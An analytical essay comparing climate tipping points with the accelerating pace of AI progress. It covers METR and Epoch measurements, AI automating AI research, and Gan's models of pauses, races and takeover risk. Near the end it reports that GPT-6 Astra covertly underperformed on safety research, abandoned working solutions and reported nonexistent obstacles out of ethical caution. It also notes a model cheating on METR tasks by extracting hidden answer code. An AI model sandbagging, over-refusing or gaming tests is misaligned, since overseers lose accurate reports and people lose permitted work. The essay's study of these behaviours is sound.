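The end-Permian disturbance was nearly the same size as the early Triassic one but about four times as fast, so comparing them comes close to testing whether speed matters. However, the early Triassic disturbance came only about 700,000 years later, when many vulnerable species had already died out.

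The Palaeocene–Eocene event is again an awkward case. Its peak input was almost the same as the 0.42 that Rothman calculated for the end-Ordovician extinction. He suggests that the carbon may have come from methane, which contains even less carbon-13 than other organic matter, so a smaller amount could have caused the same isotope shift. The event would then fall below the critical rate. The explanation is reasonable, but anyone who uses it to explain an exception should also check whether methane contributed to the mass extinctions.

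Rothman's speeds also depend on measured durations, so uneven dating could affect them as it affects the speeds of temperature change. A mass extinction can itself disrupt the carbon cycle, so a fast disturbance may be partly a consequence of the deaths. Rothman presents the thresholds as a hypothesis. *Climate Endgame*, which calls for research on catastrophic climate change, goes somewhat further by citing research that links past mass extinctions to carbon-cycle thresholds humanity could cross this century.

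*Modeling the response of the marine carbon cycle to extreme CO2 injection* (Gandhi, Lockwood and colleagues, 2026) used Rothman's model of the upper ocean to explore how such a threshold could arise. In the model, when carbonate falls, less carbon is buried and more returns to the water through recycling near the surface. A small addition of carbon fades, but a large enough one sets off a surge of dissolved carbon before the ocean recovers. The height of the surge depends very little on how far the addition exceeded the threshold.

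In the model, the threshold for a single release depends on the total carbon and the duration, but hardly at all on whether the release is steady or tails off. As in Rothman's theory, the threshold is a critical rate for long releases and a critical amount for short ones. Volcanic eruptions come in bursts, however, and sequences of bursts with the same total and overall duration produced different numbers of surges. Bursts of intermediate size and frequency produced the most. The average speed of a long volcanic episode may therefore leave out something important. The model contains no animals, so it cannot show how many species any of these surges would kill.

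### Data that would separate speed from size

The most useful new evidence would be a set of large, slow temperature changes. The end of the Triassic might supply one. Kaiho argues that an abrupt cooling caused the extinction and that a warming over about 200,000 years followed without a crisis. Song and colleagues associate the extinction with warming of about 7.4 °C. If better dating showed that most of the extinctions happened before that warming, the end of the Triassic would include a fast change that killed many species and a slower one of similar size that did not. Researchers would still have to allow for the survivors being hardier than those that had died.

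Researchers could also learn more from existing records by comparing total losses with the size and duration of climate change, rather than with its size and speed, because speed is calculated from size. They would need to reduce the best-dated records to the same resolution as the worst-dated, to check that short durations are not just a result of closer study. Kiessling and colleagues recommend comparing speeds only between changes of the same size or changes measured over the same length of time.

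The order of events within a single extinction could be even more informative. If the speed of warming caused the extinction, most species should have disappeared while the temperature was changing fastest. If species died because the water became too warm, losses should have continued near the peak even after warming had slowed. Testing this for the end-Permian extinction would require temperature records and fossils from several parts of the world, at intervals of perhaps a thousand years. It would also require a great many fossils, because the last known fossil of a rare species can be much older than its extinction.

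## How fast AI is advancing and whether it is accelerating

Unlike temperature, AI capability has no standard unit. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody can tell whether AI is improving exponentially or levelling off without a scale on which each point represents the same amount of improvement. Benchmarks, which score models on a fixed set of tasks, don't provide such a scale, because they can usually show which of two models is better but not by how much.

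Rescaling an index that has no fixed unit can turn steady growth into acceleration without changing how the index ranks models. Suppose the best models score 1, 2, 3 and 4 in successive years, which looks steady. If the index used 2 to the power of each score, the same models would get 2, 4, 8 and 16, and progress would seem to accelerate. If it used the square root of each score, progress would seem to slow down.

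### One series in two units

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it times skilled professionals on most of its software tasks, then estimates how a model's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it would succeed half the time. This measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them.

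The table uses horizons for four models from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The last two columns give the average pace since the model in the row above.

| Model | Release | Time horizon | Hours gained per year | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.5 | 3.3 |
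| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 18 | 4.0 |

Progress became more than 50 times as fast measured in hours, but about twice as fast measured in doublings. Most of the acceleration in hours would have appeared even if the doubling time had stayed constant, because a time horizon that doubles every six months gains four times as many hours each year as it did the year before.

A change in doubling time is therefore more informative. A steady doubling time stays steady whether we measure task length in minutes or hours, and even if difficulty grows with the square of task length. But this measure still depends somewhat on the scale. If going from one-week to two-week tasks is easier than going from one-minute to two-minute tasks, the doubling time will shorten even though the underlying pace hasn't changed.

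METR's measurement of Claude Opus 4.6 is also imprecise, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The doubling time since GPT-5 would be about eight months at the lower end, which is slower than before, and about six weeks at the upper end. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

### What METR and Epoch AI find

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that AI time horizons have doubled about every 197 days since 2019 and about every 131 days since 2023. METR's older set of tasks had given 165 days for the later period, so changing the tasks alone shortened the estimate by a fifth. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that time horizons have grown tenfold a year since 2024, doubling every 3.6 months. It attributes the faster pace to a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, and predicts that progress will slow once reinforcement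 learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power.

The newest models are too capable for METR's tasks to measure well, and METR considers any time-horizon estimate above 16 hours unreliable. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the answer. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

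The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years examined as over the two years before, and the faster growth began in April 2024.

A shift to a faster steady pace is different from continuing acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted the performance of later models. On three measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. This suggests that progress sped up once and then continued at the new pace, but several curves that keep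 accelerating predicted almost as well.

The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It tests models on machine-learning problems with only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not concentrated on training models for these conditions. The other three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch AI warns that progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much. In November 2026, it also tried six models on its own staff's work. According to its *Our latest work*, none of them, including the two at the top of its index, met the standard it expects of employees.

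### What the companies report

AI companies can observe their own research and test models they have not released. The table compares what three of them reported in the autumn of 2026.

| Company | Finding | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude led 26% of research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February | Anthropic's models rated internal work records on a scale of automation |
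| OpenAI | Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March | OpenAI estimated task lengths and success rates from its own work |
| Google DeepMind | Capability rose at a steady rate | DeepMind tracked an internal capability index |

Only DeepMind's figure directly measures the pace of progress. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* concerns who does the work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Claude "leads" when it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work Anthropic measured, but none of that work was fully autonomous. The jump to 26 percent at the "leads" level may exaggerate how suddenly Claude improved, because many tasks could have been just short of that level in February.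 If Claude took over mainly the easier work, research as a whole might have sped up very little.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* also reports that success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13 to 35 percent. The October agents did better on these tasks than the March agents had done on tasks half as long, so the length of task that agents could complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. Task length would also double in that time on METR's long-run trend, so this comparison alone doesn't establish acceleration. Success also varied widely by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

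In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that these figures contradict forecasts based on benchmarks. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend had predicted. Naam attributes the gap to the tidiness of benchmark tasks, which have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check.

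DeepMind found no significant acceleration even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One recent model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on November 29, DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported.

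The two statements are compatible. If new ideas are getting harder to find, DeepMind may need more help from AI just to keep the same pace. AI may also have become more useful between October and late November. Kavukcuoglu's remark is weaker evidence about the pace of progress than the index because it came without a measurement.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The strongest evidence of recent acceleration comes from METR's 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, published on November 5. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause. It attributed about 80 percent of the current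 acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

METR judged that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it did not rule out a speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times. The index favours tasks that are easy to check. The measured change in speed depends on the period chosen for comparison, as it does for temperatures in the geological record, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The figure of 1.9 is also based on the assumption that a point near the top of the index represents as much progress as a point lower down.

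Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying the details could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but said it was hard to tell by how much.

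In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model gave a much higher estimate, that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR regards this as very weak evidence. Even if the estimate were accurate, the company as a whole would speed up by less, because faster researchers still have to wait for experiments. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double the overall pace of AI progress.

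### When progress sustains its own acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues break their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration, one that needs no extra researchers or chips, into three quantities whose product must exceed 1:

(return to research) × (extra research effort from more capable AI) × (extra capability from better algorithms) > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. An algorithm is twice as efficient if it reaches the same capability with half the training compute. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year, which makes the return 1. They estimate that tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the Epoch index.

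For the process to sustain itself, those 7 points would have to triple research effort. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each point would have to add at least 15 percent. They have almost no direct evidence on how much a point adds, but make a rough estimate from Anthropic's models. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Claude gained 16 points, and staff went from little or no measurable benefit to reporting that it made them four times as productive. That comes to about 9 percent per point, so 7 points would multiply research effort by only about 1.9. The product of the three quantities would then be about 0.56.

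A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress a great deal. Suppose that people and chips alone would improve algorithms at a rate g, and that AI adds a fraction f of whatever the current rate is. Ignoring the effect of larger training runs, progress eventually settles at the rate

g/(1 − f).

If f is 0.56, progress ends up about 2.3 times as fast as it would be without the feedback, and if f is 0.9, ten times as fast. METR's finding that the pace of progress has doubled is therefore compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that the acceleration is not yet self-sustaining.

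Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but that each new point probably adds more than earlier ones did. The 12-fold figure in October was twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with a previous model. The gain per point would exceed the threshold if those reports were accurate, the newer model was less than about 4.5 points better, and research effort rose as much as staff productivity.

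### What could hold it back

Experiments are one possible bottleneck because they require computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. If AI produces ideas faster than the available chips can test them, more ideas will help little. Attempts to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips have been inconclusive.

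AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose two parts of a training process each use half the computing power, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The whole process still needs just over half the computing power it did before, so it is not quite twice as efficient. Further progress then depends on the other part. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, which can look like the start of an explosion before it fades.

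METR found some evidence of diminishing returns in a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that human contributors spent about $2,500 on each 1 percent improvement. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run and calculated, for each model, the budget at which people would become the better value. The highest of these budgets was $3,300, and the best AI improved training speed by only about 1.5 percent. But METR ran this test before the latest models came out, and the AI started from a version that people had already improved many times.

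METR saw no bottleneck inside Anthropic that was likely to prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

### A measurement that would settle the question

Unlike benchmark scores, computing power has a natural unit, the number of calculations. Companies could choose several fixed levels of performance and regularly measure how much training compute their newest methods need to reach each one. If the amount fell by a factor of three in one year and by a further factor of nine in the next, algorithmic progress would have doubled in speed, regardless of how much improvement a benchmark point represents. The tests should use finished models because measures of pretraining alone miss gains from reinforcement learning, which was Kaplan's objection to perplexity.

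Existing estimates of training efficiency are too uncertain to detect even a doubling in its rate of improvement. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that training as a whole becomes 3.5 times as efficient each year and another that it becomes 10 times as efficient. The second implies about 1.8 times as many doublings per year as the first, a gap almost as large as the acceleration METR found at Anthropic. Companies would also have to test several levels of performance, because efficiency seems to improve faster for large models than for small ones.

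A randomised trial could show how much of the acceleration comes from AI. A company could give some research teams its newest model and others an older one, keep the number of people and chips the same, and compare how much the teams' discoveries reduce the computing power needed for training. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, a model five points better would have to make research slightly more than twice as productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. Companies may be reluctant to be the only ones to publish such results, so Sarma and colleagues suggest companies agree on common standards for measuring how much AI automates AI research.

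## How much risk a slowdown in AI would remove

How much safer a slower pace of AI progress would be depends on what people achieve with the extra time, so measurements of that progress can't determine it. Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out what would follow from one set of guesses.

Most of the guesses come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. The group is a nonprofit whose proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July. Its August post describes four ways to slow American companies:

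- Companies stop improving their best models for a while and use all their computing power to serve customers.
- Companies reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research, perhaps 70 and 25 percent. They publish the safety work, so anyone who passed off capability research as safety research would be giving it to competitors.
- Companies use only older models for AI research, perhaps ones that finished training at least nine months earlier.
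- Outside assessors estimate the risk each company is running, and the government caps it, perhaps at a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe a month.

The AI Futures Project considers the risk cap the best option if governments can run it well. It admits that 1 percent a month is an enormous risk, since American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. In its example, takeoff is the period from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed, takeoff would last 18 months and carry a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover, which the cap could reduce to about 40 percent. The group says it is highly uncertain and offers these numbers only as an illustration. Gan's results rest on these judgments and further assumptions, and none of the risk inputs was measured.

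### What the model counts

In Gan's model, a company divides its computing power, which doubles every six months, among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, customers get 45 percent, capability research 50 percent and safety research 5 percent. Recursive self-improvement speeds up progress, so the second half of the rise in capability takes only the last 3 of the 18 months. Three-quarters of the danger also falls in those three months.

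Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that reduces every later hazard by the same proportion:

hazard rate = (state risk per month + transition risk per unit of capability × speed) × e^(−S).

Transition risk here has a ζ of 1, as in Jones's models, so faster progress does not in itself increase it. Without safety research, a steadily slower pace would only add state risk. Delay reduces total risk only if safety knowledge grows fast enough in the extra months to outweigh the added exposure.

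For a short pause, after which development resumes along the same path, the cumulative hazard removed per month of waiting is

mA − w,

where m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead and w is the hazard rate during the pause. At the start of takeoff this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. By month 16 it is negative, because the existing AI has become dangerous to keep running and there is less hazard left to prevent.

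On these numbers, a year's pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. But this drop is an assumption, because Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause would produce the 40 percent that the AI Futures Project had guessed for its risk cap. We therefore can't use the model to test whether a year would remove that much risk, only to work out what else would follow if it did.

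The 75 percent figure is also disputed. Gan cites forecasters who put the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. If a year's pause removed the same proportion of the risk, it would reduce a 25 percent risk to 10 percent and a 5 percent risk to about 2 percent.

### Learning first, then building

Gan asks whether a regulator could promise both a ceiling on the hazard rate and a limit on delay. In Gan's example, the ceiling is about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies, and no level of capability may arrive more than a year late.

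Without any safety knowledge, the state risk of the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling. Safety research would have to halve that risk 5.8 times to reach the ceiling. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, so this would take at least 17 months. The company has 30 months, the original 18 plus the year's delay. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy could keep both promises.

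One way a company can keep them is to learn first and then replay the original development path. For a year, it puts all its computing power into safety research. By the end of that year, its computing power has quadrupled, so an eighth of it does as much capability research as half did at the start. The company uses that eighth to repeat the original 18 months of development and puts the rest into safety.

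Under this policy, both promises hold as long as safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. The chance of catastrophe is 8 percent at that minimum and only 2 percent at the assumed productivity. Customers get nothing for 30 months, but they lose only 13 percent of the value of five years' services, because growing computing power and better models make the later years far more valuable. In another version, learning lasts seven and a half months and customers receive services during the replay. They lose about 4 percent of the value of five years' services, but the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent even at the assumed productivity.

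These low risks depend on lessons from early models continuing to protect people from much stronger ones. If half of that knowledge became useless as capability rose, safety research would have to be slightly more productive than assumed for the year of learning to keep the hazard under the ceiling. In the model, computing power also keeps doubling while the company has no customers to help pay for it.

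### If safety research is less productive

The next table shows the risk of catastrophe, calculated from Gan's results, for different ways of using a year's delay. The risk at full speed is 75 percent in every column, so the columns differ only in how much safety research achieves.

| Policy | Productivity as assumed | A quarter as productive | No effect at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 16% | 60% | 80% |
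| Pause, with research computing moved to safety | 20% | 54% | 70% |
| Pause, with all computing serving customers | 63% | 69% | 71% |
| Ceiling on the hazard rate | 65% | over 99% | development never finishes |
| Older models only for AI research | 68% | 87% | 92% |

A year's delay removes little risk if it adds little to safety research, even under the original assumptions. If safety research is weak, the ceiling and the rule about older models are worse than no slowdown, because both put most of their delay at the end of takeoff, when each month of exposure is most dangerous.

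The ceiling's effect depends partly on what the calculation holds fixed. If safety research is half as productive but the models are no less dangerous, the risk at full speed rises to 94 percent. The original ceiling then lowers the risk to 88 percent, but only by delaying AI by almost 33 months, far longer than the year the regulator promised.

The table is also only a partial test of the AI Futures Project's favourite option. Gan's ceiling makes a company slow down and move computing power to safety, but the AI Futures Project hopes a cap would also lead companies to withdraw misaligned models or choose safer, less efficient designs. The project also expects time to be more valuable late in takeoff, because more capable AI could help with safety research. If safety research became three times as productive over the course of takeoff, the ceiling would cut the risk to about 10 percent, slightly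 better than any other policy in the table.

Those who share Yudkowsky and Soares's view would expect results close to the last column, at least for a delay of a year or two. The dispute about pacing is therefore largely about how productive safety research is, which is the number Gan had to assume.

### When to pause

Nick Bostrom's 2026 working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* weighs the same gains in safety against exposure. According to Gan, a later pause can be worth more than an earlier one in Bostrom's model with several phases. Researchers may learn more from stronger models, and what they learn has less time to become obsolete. But a later pause can't protect anyone from the dangers that came before it, and people have to live with a more dangerous AI while it lasts.

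Gan compares start dates for a year-long pause that moves research computing to safety. Under the original assumptions, pausing immediately is best and cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent if development then follows its original path. If safety research becomes three times as productive during takeoff and half of early knowledge is lost, the best time to start is just after month 9, which results in a risk of 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause.

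This favours pausing early when nobody is sure how far takeoff has progressed. Even in the case most favourable to waiting, an immediate pause gives up only 3 percentage points of risk reduction, whereas a pause that starts too late can fail to prevent most of the danger or even add to it.

Computing power continues to build up during a pause. After a year's pause at the start, a company that returned to its usual research share would have much more of it, and so would finish takeoff only about five months late. In the model, this catch-up lowers risk by shortening the time spent at dangerous levels, which is why pauses help slightly even in the last column of the table. If ζ were above 1, however, the rush after the pause could add risk. Bostrom lists this build-up of computing power among the ways a pause could backfire.

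### The steps taken so far

In his November essay, Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes legislation based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, pacing, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Under such a speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

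This resembles the rule about older models, but with a much shorter wait. Adding a three-month wait to Gan's equations lengthens takeoff by about three and a half months but leaves the risk at roughly 75 percent, because the extra safety knowledge and the extra exposure almost cancel out. That is a reason to do more safety research than usual during the wait, not a reason to reject the wait. The AI Futures Project also argues for its own rule on the grounds that a misaligned model that can't yet work on AI research can't sabotage it or train a successor to share its goals. This is one of the best arguments for waiting, and Gan's equations leave it out.

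Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. In a December response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days.

The two figures measure different things. Six weeks is the delay to the start of one company's training run. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during the delay, so it could start the run with better methods, and its competitors did not have to wait. Growing computing power also makes up some of the lost time. In Gan's model, a complete six-week halt to capability research at the start of takeoff would postpone the end of takeoff by only about 15 days, and delaying one stage of one company's work would postpone it by much less.

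A delay of two or three days would also remove very little risk. Under the formula for the value of a month, a delay of that length at the start of takeoff would lower a 75 percent risk by about a quarter of a percentage point. The large reductions in Gan's papers come from delaying the whole frontier by a year or more, and often from moving a lot of computing power to safety. Anthropic's delay may still make its next model safer, a benefit that an estimate of lost time does not include.

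### Rival companies

Gan (2026) explains in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* why companies might not slow down enough by themselves. Each company counts only part of the danger its speed creates, but delay reduces its chance of leading the market. In the paper's example of a three-way race, a company accepts another month of delay only if that removes at least 0.083 of cumulative hazard. If one rule bound all three companies, they would jointly accept a month that removed just 0.0025, because none would lose ground to the others.

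If the companies race, takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk. The common rule that is best for the companies as a group lengthens takeoff to 69 months and cuts the risk to 6 percent. If only one company adopted the slow pace, the others would reduce the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50 to 35 percent. The risk would fall to 57 percent, a drop about 27 percent as large as the one under the common rule.

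Gan set the strength of competition so that the companies would race at the assumed speed, so the model is not evidence that real companies race this hard. It shows why a company might support a rule that binds every company while refusing to slow down alone. If the risk at full speed were 25 percent instead, the rule would still reduce it to about 4 percent.

Safety audits alone would remove less of the risk. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed. If audits led every company to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the companies in the model would respond by racing faster, and the risk would fall only to 54 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would fall to 4 percent.

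### Rival countries

Critics object that a slowdown would give China the lead, because rules for American companies do not bind Chinese ones. The AI Futures Project replies that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and weaker models and methods to steal.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out how much time this could give the leader. Suppose copying closes a fraction δ of the gap each month, while the follower's own research closes a fixed amount a. If the leader stops with a gap of G, the follower catches up after

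ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months.

A follower gains less from copying the leader as the gap between them narrows. If copying supplies 80 percent of the follower's progress at first, and the follower had been keeping pace, a six-month lead lasts about 12 months after the leader stops. Gan took the 12 months from the AI Futures Project's estimates and worked backward to infer how much the follower must be copying. If China relied mainly on its own research, the lead would disappear sooner.

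Even if the leader stays ahead, the follower's AI could cause the catastrophe. The table gives the worldwide risk under two assumptions about what happens when the first country completes takeoff.

| What the leader does while the follower races | The danger from both countries ends | The other country continues through its own takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for a year and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
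| Sets minimum shares for customers and safety | 41% | 86% |
| Caps its hazard rate | 97% | 99% |
| Uses older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |

The reply to the objection about rivals therefore only partly succeeds. A leader may be able to pause for a year without losing its lead, but the pause greatly reduces worldwide risk only if completing takeoff first lets the leader end the danger from the follower's AI. A hazard cap can even raise worldwide risk, because it slows the leader near the end and gives the follower time to reach the most dangerous levels.

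An agreement could achieve more. If both countries paused for three years and continued safety research, the risk would fall to about 2 percent, assuming again that the first country to finish ends the danger from both. But each would be tempted to cheat. A secret programme could catch up with the paused leader in 12 months at the start of the pause, but in less than 6 months after two years, because computing power would have grown. Inspectors would then have to find violations sooner, which would cost more.

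In Gan's main example, inspections become too expensive to sustain the agreement after about 19 months. Halving their cost lets the agreement last almost 32 months, while doubling the cost prevents an agreement from the start. If the countries also verify that the follower does as much safety research as the leader, the agreement can last about 25 months instead of 19. The AI Futures Project's plan for 2040 includes a five-year pause, so it would probably need cheaper inspections, faster responses to cheating or stronger safety commitments.

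These dates depend on invented values for what each government would gain or lose. Gan finds that using the risks from the takeoff scenario instead, the agreement would hold only from about month 6 to month 10. At first, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating, so its threat to resume development would not deter anyone. By month 10, inspections would cost too much.

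## Where the comparison between climate and AI breaks down

Gan's models start from AI, but the idea that a change can be ruinous purely because it is fast comes mainly from climate science and ecology. Its proponents want to extend it to human affairs. Ritchie and colleagues include infrastructure and the economy among the systems that now face rapid change, although the only human system they model is a power grid. *Rate-Induced Tipping* (2021) points to a related "chasing problem" in economics, in which prices adjust toward a moving balance of supply and demand.

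The insurance broker WTW applied the argument to finance in 2023. It warned that a fast rise in weather claims could make cover unaffordable and threaten insurers' business, whereas insurers and their customers can adjust to a gradual rise. It also suggested that central banks can cause financial instability by raising interest rates too quickly. WTW did not fit a model for either argument.

Vasconcelos, Marquitti and colleagues (2023) apply the theory directly to AI in *Rate-Induced Transitions in Networked Complex Adaptive Systems*. They built a general model of a system that adapts to its surroundings, and gave possible examples ranging from coral reefs to banks. In one example, AI develops faster than the institutions that govern it can adapt, and does far more harm than good. They offer no data for this example, and they exaggerate in claiming that AI develops many orders of magnitude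 faster than governance. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major laws typically take years. If a law takes four years, the difference is a factor of about 50, which is less than two orders of magnitude.

Nobody appears to have fitted a rate-induced tipping model to AI. The closest match is *A Unified Framework for Single- and Double-Fold Tipping* (2026), a preprint that reuses a climate equation and relabels temperature as AI capability. In its simpler version, capability X obeys

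dX/dt = F − aX + apX²,

where F is a forcing such as investment and computing power, aX represents obstacles to progress, and apX² represents AI improving itself. If F exceeds a/(4p), no stable state remains and capability runs away, however slowly F got there. Below that level, a steadily rising F can't tip the system at any speed, because the threshold never moves past the state in which the system started. The preprint also casts AI as the system that tips, whereas in the argument for pacing AI is the forcing and society has to keep up with it.

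### Matching the parts

A rate-induced tipping model of AI would need a counterpart to each part of the climate version. The table uses the Atlantic overturning circulation as its climate example.

| Part | Atlantic overturning circulation | AI and society |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing | Meltwater and warming | Growth in AI capability |
| Response time | Decades to centuries, while heat and salt spread through the ocean | Years for a major law, unknown for alignment |
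| Stable state | A strong circulation | People in control of AI, with no agreed way to measure it |
| Threshold | The edge of a basin of attraction, which researchers can locate in models | Unknown |
| Catastrophe | Collapse of the circulation | Permanent loss of control, or extinction |

The comparison in the first row is inexact. Vasconcelos and colleagues define the forcing as something that affects the system without being affected by it. Meltwater roughly fits that definition, but AI doesn't, because the companies that build it belong to the society that has to adapt. This makes speed less dangerous in one respect, since people can slow AI directly. But AI also helps to build better AI, so society may soon have to keep up with a faster pace than today's.

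### AI working on its own safeguards

Society might adjust faster as AI improves, because AI can help with safety research and defence, whereas an ocean doesn't adjust faster when more meltwater flows into it. In the lag model, the lag settles at the speed of change multiplied by the response time. If AI doubled the speed of capability research and halved the response time of protection, the lag would stay the same. If AI helped protection more than capability, faster progress could make people safer.

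The same AI ability can help both defenders and attackers. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can find weaknesses in companies' systems faster, but OpenAI said this also makes those weaknesses easier to exploit (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*).

It is unclear how much AI speeds up safety research. By mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. These figures show that researchers rely heavily on AI, but they don't measure how much faster the research went or how much of it concerned safety.

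Cunningham and colleagues give a reason to think that safety might benefit less. They distinguish the narrow abilities that help AI score well on AI research benchmarks from the broad abilities that matter in the rest of the economy. The narrow ones could improve much faster. Making training more efficient suits narrow abilities because success is easy to score. Working out whether a model has dangerous goals has no clear score, and persuading a legislature to act is even harder to score.

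There is also evidence that people can't fully trust current AI with safety work. In August, OpenAI's researchers noticed that when they gave GPT-6 Astra safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. OpenAI then tested the model on pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content, changing only the names, comments and documentation so that one looked like safety research and the other like capability research. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes the result that Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the work looked like safety research and about 16 percent when it looked like capability research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

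The cause seems to involve ethical doubts. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on the study, the gap was still 5 percentage points after OpenAI removed the tasks that Astra openly refused. It shrank to 0.75 points when OpenAI removed every task in which Astra's written reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by 50 percent. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research, and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation.

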